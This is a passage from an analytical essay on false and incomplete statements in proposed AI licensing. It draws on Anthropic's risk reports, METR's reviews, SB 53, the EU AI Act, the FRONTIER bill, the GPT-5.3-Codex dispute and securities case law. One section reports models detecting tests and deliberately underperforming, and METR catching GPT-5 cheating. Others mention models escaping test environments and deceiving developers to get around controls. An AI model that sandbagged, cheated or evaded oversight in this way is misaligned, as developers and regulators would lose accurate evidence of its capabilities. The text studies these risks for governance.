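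A developer could also rely on saturated tests, on which models already score close to the maximum. If the previous model scored 96 percent and the new one scores 98, the improvement looks trivial even if the new model is far more capable. Honest developers run into the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, which left the company less sure of its conclusion.

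Without a fixed list of results to report, developers mostly follow company habit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of models whose weights anyone can download. About 75 percent had documentation with safety-specific fields. The amount written about safety depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity, and safety claims often came without the test protocol needed to repeat them. Most of these are not frontier models, and counting safety keywords is a crude measure of candour. Still, the survey shows that a reader can infer little from a missing result when nobody has said which results to expect. A licensing body could fix the tests before the applicant sees any scores and require an automatic register of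 every run, including abandoned ones.

Redaction, or blacking out parts of a document before others see it, can hide unfavourable results from everyone except the licensing authority, or from the authority too. The authority should always hold the unredacted original so that it can see what was removed. Public readers can still learn whether the redactions affect the findings. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, the company could remove non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

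An omission from a report is harder to notice than a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

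### Stronger models that stay inside the company

An applicant can describe its public models accurately but omit a better one that only its staff use. The omission affects estimates of how fast the company is advancing. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by steady progress. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. Computing records would reveal such a model, because running it for daily staff use requires chips. The date on which most employees got access to it would also reveal it.

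Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. They include models that are also on public sale if the company uses them for such work. Their questions fall under four headings:

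- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, what share of the company's internal computing for running models they take up, and where their abilities differ from those of the public models.
- Usage: what tasks they do, how long they work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
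- Safety mitigations: what monitoring is in place, whether staff have tried to get a model to fool it, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, what it will do about worrying behaviour, and how it revises its rules.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company that can't answer every question should first report which behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safety mitigations it uses, and what share of training changes experts review. They want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The company would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

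The question about differences from public models would be the most effective one against an applicant who discloses selectively. It would require an applicant with a stronger internal model to either describe that model or give a false answer, whereas otherwise the applicant could leave it out without saying anything false.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check the report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the reports as a written record. That seems optimistic for a licence, since a written record deters only a company that expects someone to compare it with the internal logs, and a six-month head start may be worth the risk. They also warn that a duty to publish may discourage a company from examining itself closely. An applicant that never ran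 a test has no bad result to leave out, so a licensing body would have to require certain tests as well as the disclosure of results.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that for the doubling to count, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

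METR had criticised Anthropic's reporting on this subject before. In its original review of the February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This error mattered because the sample was so small, and it made the result look more reassuring, although a single miscount is as likely to be carelessness as anything else.

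Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. In the public version, it estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, which did not meet the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Early reactions included praise from Mowshowitz, who welcomed the amount of unflattering detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

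METR's staff, who had begun work at Anthropic two days earlier, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts that version's central estimate of the acceleration at just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, at which a year of work would produce about 11 days less than two years of baseline progress. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

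METR nevertheless agreed in its review that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. Zinner reports that METR thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The August conclusion may therefore have been right, but the complaint is that the public could not see how close the judgement was.

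METR published the review on 5 November with a broader assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

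The main public evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that METR judged most of them to fit about equally well. An applicant that wanted its progress to look slow could therefore publish the 1.1 figure with its full calculations, and a check of the arithmetic would find no error. The only ways to prevent this would be to fix the method in advance or to require applicants to report the whole range.

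METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check it. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR was working by agreement with Anthropic and had no power to insist. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A licensing body would need the legal power to demand the evidence.

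Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster research could add to the danger that the report was about. It justifies withholding details from competitors, but it does not explain why the public version gave "less than 2" without saying how close to 2 the estimate was.

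Anthropic changed its prospectus twice on this point over the same weeks, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

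A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's trajectory. Anthropic says it acted on an expectation because much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show a faster pace, the research behind them is finished. But Anthropic does not name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't test the forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

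Some thought Anthropic was late. Ajeya Cotra judged from METR's public report that the company had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR, but she wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Mowshowitz backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company so that legislators could see all the evidence.

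None of these critics alleged that Anthropic meant to mislead. The August wording resembled a half-truth, because "less than 2" accurately reported the central estimate but left out the company's own view that the true figure might be above 2. However, the public version admitted reduced confidence, and Anthropic itself gave METR the private version that revealed the gap, both of which count against an intent to mislead. The same wording would matter more on a licence application, because an official would be deciding whether the applicant was above or below the threshold. The form could avoid the problem by asking for the central estimate, the range and the chance that the true value exceeds the threshold.

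### When the model holds back

A score can also be too low because of the model itself. Some models detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. A model might attempt fewer dangerous actions, or deliberately do worse on a task it could complete. A developer that reports such a score in good faith has made an incorrect declaration but has not lied. Its position differs from that of the diesel carmakers whose engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. If a developer trained its model to fail tests, the developer would be responsible for the deception, as those carmakers were.

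METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested GPT-5 in 2025, using AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's progress report, the review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating, which can raise a score. The result covers only one model, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on the reviewer being able to read the reasoning and on any intent to underperform appearing in it.

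A company's internal use of a model provides a second check on its test results. Suppose a model fails nearly all the hacking problems in the official test, but the company's security team has been using it for months to find flaws of the same difficulty. Somebody at the company then had reason to doubt the score, although the discrepancy does not show whether the model held back or the testers did a poor job. The dates on the security team's messages would show whether that reason existed before the company submitted its application.

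## False-statement rules in current AI law and the first disputes under them

California, New York and the European Union can already penalise some false statements by AI developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and a bill in Congress would add federal rules. None of these is a licensing regime. Their clauses cover public reports and answers to regulators, so a licensing body could borrow from them but would have to fill some gaps.

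### California's rule

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits such risks, and it may not mislead anyone about whether it follows that framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

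The ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement, including in an interview, but the statement must concern catastrophic risk or the framework. That leaves out much of what a licence applicant would declare. A false compute figure or an undisclosed second training site might fall outside the ban. A developer that said "Three outside firms reviewed our security" when two of the firms had found serious flaws would probably violate it, because the word "misleading" covers half-truths and securing a model's weights is part of managing catastrophic risk. Saying nothing about a matter violates the ban only if the law required the developer to disclose it.

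SB 53 exempts a false statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", but it does not require the state to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely declares a model safe after reading a colleague's one-line summary may still fall outside the exemption because it was unreasonable not to ask for the test results. The exemption therefore works much like a negligence standard. The developer would probably have to prove that it applies, since defendants usually carry that burden.

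Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The law does not require an executive to sign anything. The penalty clause covers only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with a frontier model but less revenue is still bound by the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would need another law to penalize it.

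### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Instead of publishing their assessments of models used internally, developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

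The exemption is easier to defend than the smaller penalty, because a developer that faced a fine for every honest error would have good reason to publish as little as possible. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still worried that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A company can stay silent in interviews, but less easily in its official documents, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model.

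The lower penalty mainly makes deliberate deception cheaper. It does little to reduce the fear of honest error, since the exemption already protects reasonable mistakes. In the earlier example of a false capability forecast, the fine would have to reach $2.5 billion to remove the profit. That would take 250 violations at $10 million each, or 2,500 at $1 million. SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If a company repeats one false sentence in five documents, the state could argue for five violations and the company for one, but both counts are far too low to remove the profit.

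Legislators also limited the incidents that a developer must report. Under the final text, a developer must report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose model escaped its test environment without hurting anyone could therefore often lawfully leave the escape unreported. It would have to report the escape if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk.

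### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of what the legislature first approved. The higher maximum applies only after the state has caught a developer once, and a developer might apply for very few licences in a decade.

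Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the resulting law with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws may still set different standards of fault, so a developer operating in all three states has to check each law's wording.

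The EU's AI Act penalises false statements that companies make when an authority asks them for information. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets a lower maximum, generally 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

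The word "incomplete" extends the rule to omissions that SB 53 would not cover. Suppose the Commission asks for every cyber test that a provider ran on a model, and the provider sends 12 of 212 results. The answer violates the rule even if all 12 results are accurate, because the request obliged the provider to supply the rest. If the Commission had asked only for "relevant" results, the provider could dispute which ones were relevant. The Commission must specify in its request what information it requires and warn of the possible fine. The provider's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible, and no executive has to vouch personally for the answer.

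This is the closest existing model for a licence application, which also consists of questions from an authority. Its weakness is that the Commission must know what to ask. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for incomplete answers to an official's questions.

### The FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has more detailed rules than any of these laws, but it is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

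The bill would require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, the developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression about any subject the report must cover. The ban on false impressions covers half-truths, and neither ban requires the falsehood to be material. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith adds little protection, because few people who know that a statement is inaccurate make it in good faith.

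The word "knowingly" makes this rule much weaker against careless developers than California's. The executive who relied on a one-line summary could be liable under SB 53, but under the bill she would have a defence even if her reliance was unreasonable. A company could exploit the standard by keeping its spokespeople away from the engineers who know the facts. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than a failure to ask.

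The required subjects include intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and their results. Training compute is not among them, although it determines which models the bill covers. The ban also does not apply to interviews, or to the confidential summaries of risks from internal models that large developers would normally send to the Commerce Department every three months. A licensing law would need a clause covering every document in the application.

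**Registration.** A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The statement resembles a licence application but needs no approval. It gives the developer's names, offices, contacts and owners, including anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer. Those details could help an authority link sister companies that had divided a training run between them.

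A developer would have to pay $10,000 for each day of noncompliance if the statement contained false information, whether or not it knew the information was false. Strict liability is appropriate for names and addresses, but the penalty is too small if the false detail hides the common ownership of four companies that each trained part of one model.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on their safety arrangements at least every six months. The assessor's lead partner would have to sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the assessor was qualified and had no conflict of interest, and that the work followed the rules. The lead auditor in a separate annual check on compliance with the framework would also have to sign.

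No executive of the developer has to sign a similar certificate, so the person who vouches for the report is an outsider who depends on the developer for much of the evidence. The bill gives assessors a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and requires them to describe any material limit on that access. These are stronger terms than METR had at Anthropic. An assessor may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the bill sets no fine for doing so, and the main sanction is loss of the assessor's licence.

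Within 30 days of receiving an assessment, the developer must send the Commerce Department a post-assessment report with the main findings and the assessor's opinion of the developer's planned corrections. A material misrepresentation or omission in this report is a violation even if the developer did not know of it, and the good-faith exception does not apply. The standard is therefore stricter for this filing than for a report to the public.

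If the assessor later determines that a statement in the post-assessment report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading, it must send a supplemental report to the department and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to tell the assessor what it will do, and the department must receive a response within 21 days of the supplemental report. Suppose a developer reports in March that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model, then gives a new team unmonitored access in May. The assessor's seven days start when it concludes that the March statement is out of date, which could be long after May. The developer has no matching duty to correct the statement as soon as it knows. A licence should impose that duty on the applicant, which will usually know first.

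The bill would also require a developer to send the department an unredacted copy of most documents that it publishes. SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents and keep the removed information itself for five years.

| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind and defence | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; large developers' statements about following their frameworks | No proof of knowledge needed; reasonable good-faith statements exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | California Attorney General |
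| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Replies to the Commission's formal requests | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| FRONTIER bill: transparency report | Required subjects | Knowledge; reasonable good-faith statements exempt | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER bill: registration | Identity, offices, owners and contacts | No proof of knowledge needed; no stated defence | $10,000 per day | Same |
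| FRONTIER bill: post-assessment report | Material misrepresentations and omissions | No proof of knowledge needed; no stated defence | $1 million per violation per day | Same |

None of the rules in the table requires a developer's executive to sign. The bill provides for up to ten years in prison, but only for people who wilfully violate an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or who get someone else to violate one.

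The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that he preferred uniform standards to fifty separate state regimes. "Knowingly" would probably replace California's stricter test for false statements in developers' public reports. Because the bill bars only "new" obligations, there is some room to argue that existing state laws would survive. States could still use general laws that do not single out AI developers.

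### What a million dollars a day amounts to

The maximum penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year. The bill's strictest rules apply to developers that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months and had revenue of more than $5 billion. A developer at that spending minimum averages about $9.1 million a day, so a year of maximum penalties would equal about 40 days of its spending. A year of penalties for a false registration would come to $3.65 million, or less than ten hours of spending.

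A company that stood to gain $500 million from a lie would still come out $135 million ahead if it were certain to pay a $365 million penalty. With a 20 percent chance of detection and proof, the expected penalty falls to $73 million. These figures assume that a court imposes the maximum and counts a false report as a new violation each day it stays uncorrected. A developer could argue that it published the report once and so committed a single violation, with a penalty of $1 million. The bill treats each day on which a violation "continues" as a separate violation, but does not specify whether a published falsehood continues. A licensing law should state that a false statement is a continuing violation until the applicant corrects it. This would also give applicants a reason to quickly correct any false statements they discover.

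The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's annual turnover. It passes €365 million at a turnover of about €12.2 billion and reaches €600 million at €20 billion. But a percentage of turnover is a poor measure for a developer that spends billions before it sells much. If its turnover is €200 million, 3 percent is only €6 million, so the €15 million alternative applies. A licensing body could base its fines on training expenditure instead, because even a developer without customers has to pay for chips.

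Sanctions could go beyond financial penalties. The bill would let a court order a developer to comply, and a developer publicly found to have been deceptive could lose customers or government contracts. But these laws give regulators no licence to revoke, so a developer that misled them would normally keep the model and the lead it had gained.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the AI watchdog group The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI considered it capable of facilitating serious cyber harm.

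The framework calls for extra safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had given this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

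Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Its conclusion is therefore harder to check, though not necessarily false.

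The accusation could support two claims under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework. SB 53 penalises this separately from misleading statements, and the good-faith exemption does not cover it. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not by itself be a defence. The second is that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. The exemption would protect the company from this claim if its reading was both sincere and reasonable, even if the court preferred another.

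The admission that the wording was ambiguous helps OpenAI on the second claim, because reasonable people can disagree about an ambiguous text. It helps less on the first, because OpenAI wrote the framework and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A court might not apply that rule here, since a framework is not a contract, but developers would then benefit from writing vague commitments and choosing an interpretation when a model was ready for release.

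SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The clarification may have been such a change. If the original text required safeguards whenever cyber risk was high, adding a condition about autonomy would change the rule. If the text already included that condition, the safety report only explained it. A regulator would have to check the framework's wording at the time of release, so it needs dated copies of every version.

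A licensing body could prevent much of this argument by requiring applicants to state each trigger for a safeguard as a test result or other fact an inspector can check. It could also announce that it will apply the stricter reading of an ambiguous promise unless the applicant asked for a ruling before release.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicise its accusation but could not sue for penalties itself. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court had ruled on the accusation or OpenAI's answer to it.

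### California's suit against OpenAI

In mid-November 2026, the California Attorney General's office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state must still prove these claims.

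The allegation combines unsafe conduct with deception. Either can occur without the other, so each requires its own evidence. To show that the safeguards were inadequate, the state would need records of the tests, what the models had access to and what the monitors detected. To show that OpenAI misled the public, it would also have to compare what the company said, or failed to say when it had a duty to speak, with what was happening.

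Under SB 53, a claim of deception would have to rest on a statement about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. A general assurance that a company takes safety seriously is probably too vague. If a company said it isolates every dangerous test from the internet, and one had been connected, the statement would be specific enough to support a claim, provided that the isolation was meant to limit catastrophic risk. If the framework promised this isolation, the state could also claim that the company had failed to follow the framework, without proving that anyone was misled.

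A developer that said nothing would be harder to punish, because SB 53 might not require it to report an escape that injured no one. The FRONTIER bill would require a developer to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model, even if no one was injured. A developer that failed to do so could face penalties of $1 million a day.

The word "knowingly" in the state's allegation refers to how OpenAI developed and tested its models. SB 53 would not require proof of such knowledge, but evidence of it could still be decisive. If internal messages showed that the staff responsible for a public assurance knew the safeguards were missing, the company could hardly claim it gave the assurance in good faith. If only a separate engineering team knew, the company might argue that its spokespeople were sincere, and the state would answer that it was unreasonable not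 to ask the engineers.

California's attorney general can sue AI companies for deception without relying on SB 53, under the state's general laws against unfair competition and false advertising. These carry civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. At the maximum rate, 400 violations equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53, and a popular AI product has millions of users. Judges have wide discretion over the total. But these laws protect consumers and the public, who might never see a confidential licence application, so a licensing law would need its own penalty for misleading the authority.

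## Forecasts, opinions and omissions in US securities law

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their uncertain prospects to investors who know much less about the business. Investors sue when forecasts fail, so judges have spent decades deciding when a prediction, an opinion or an omission amounts to a lie. A licensing body for AI would face the same question, but applicants would usually be tempted to understate what their models can do, whereas companies tend to exaggerate their prospects to investors.

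Investors rely mainly on two rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, issued under a 1934 statute, covers statements, including press releases, connected with any purchase or sale of securities. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent to deceive, which lower courts generally take to include recklessness, but a buyer suing the company under section 11 need not prove intent. Under both rules, the falsehood or omission must be material.

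### Material facts and uncertain events

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) set the test for materiality. National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC's voting shares and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that they had omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

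The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this too low a standard, because a company afraid of liability for trivial omissions would bury its shareholders in trivial information. It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, and that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The shareholders already knew about the 34 percent stake and the five nominees, so the president's additional title was not important enough for Northway to win without a trial.

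A licensing body could keep the lower standard described earlier, under which a fact need only be capable of influencing its decision. Its specialists can handle more detail than ordinary shareholders can, and a wrong decision could endanger people who had no part in it.

The Court has also refused to replace this judgement with a statistical cut-off. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case in which a drug manufacturer argued unsuccessfully that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. Suppose a developer finds that 4 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with its model's help, compared with 1 of 20 without it. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but by the same reasoning the developer could not omit the result for that reason alone.

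Materiality is harder to judge when an event may never happen, as in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic began discussing a merger with another company, Combustion Engineering, in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial, when the price was between about $20 and $30, sued under Rule 10b-5.

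Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed in principle on price and structure. One argument for that rule was that earlier disclosure would mislead investors, since talks often collapse. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that investors can understand that mergers are risky. It said the need for secrecy did not justify the rule either, because secrecy has no bearing on whether the information matters to an investor. It also did not accept that managers' wish for a clear rule justified ignoring important facts.

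The Court weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations indicate how probable a merger is. The size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price indicate how much it would matter. The Court returned the case to the lower courts to apply this test, and expressly said it was not addressing earnings forecasts and similar projections.

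Extending the test to AI capabilities is therefore an inference, but a natural one. Suppose a developer's staff believe there is a 10 percent chance that a planned model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The harm would be so great that even this low probability is material, whereas a 90 percent chance that the model will write slightly better biology essays probably is not.

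Basic could have avoided the problem by saying "no comment", which the Court treated as generally equivalent to silence. A licence applicant would not have that option if the form required an answer.

### When an opinion misleads

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) bears most directly on insincere or careless forecasts. Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. It wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had received illegal kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought shares sued under section 11. The funds alleged only that Omnicare's stated belief was wrong, not that Omnicare had lied about holding it.

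The appeals court thought that was enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It contrasted "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". If the coffee is cold, the first statement is false, but the second is still true as long as the speaker believed the coffee was hot. A sincere opinion is therefore not an untrue statement of fact just because events prove it wrong.

An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false statement of fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If there is no such technology, she can be liable even if she sincerely believes the televisions have the highest resolution.

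A sincere opinion can also mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. The sentence could mislead if the company consulted no lawyer, ignored its lawyers' advice or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. But the company need not disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, omitting the junior lawyer's view would not make the opinion misleading, even if that lawyer turned out to be right.

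Readers also infer from a specific opinion that the speaker has checked the facts more carefully. The Court observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than a belief that there is enough stock to meet demand. A licence applicant that volunteers a precise forecast therefore implies that it has done more work than one that gives a vague forecast. This gives applicants a reason to be vague unless the form asks for numbers.

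The Court sent the case back because neither lower court had applied the right test to the omissions. One of Omnicare's lawyers had allegedly warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. The lower courts had to consider whether Omnicare had left out this warning, how much weight the lawyer's view deserved, and whether the cautions in the filing were enough.

Justice Scalia agreed with the Court about false opinions but not about omissions. He thought an opinion implies only that the speaker considers its basis sufficient, whereas the majority relied on what a reasonable investor would expect. Under his approach, a company could much more easily defend a poorly researched forecast if it thought its research was adequate. But he accepted that readers may presume expertise on matters that a registration statement must cover. If a licence form required a forecast of biological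 capability, the authority would therefore have some basis, even under Scalia's approach, for expecting competent work behind the answer.

Under *Omnicare*, section 11 does not apply if a company states an opinion it does not believe but the opinion happens to be correct. The Court reasoned that such a statement is unlikely to hurt anyone. This exception would suit a licensing body badly, because a developer that expects a dangerous capability but denies it deprives the authority of the chance to demand precautions, even if the capability never appears. A licensing law should therefore penalise insincere forecasts whether or not they prove correct.

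### When silence counts as a lie

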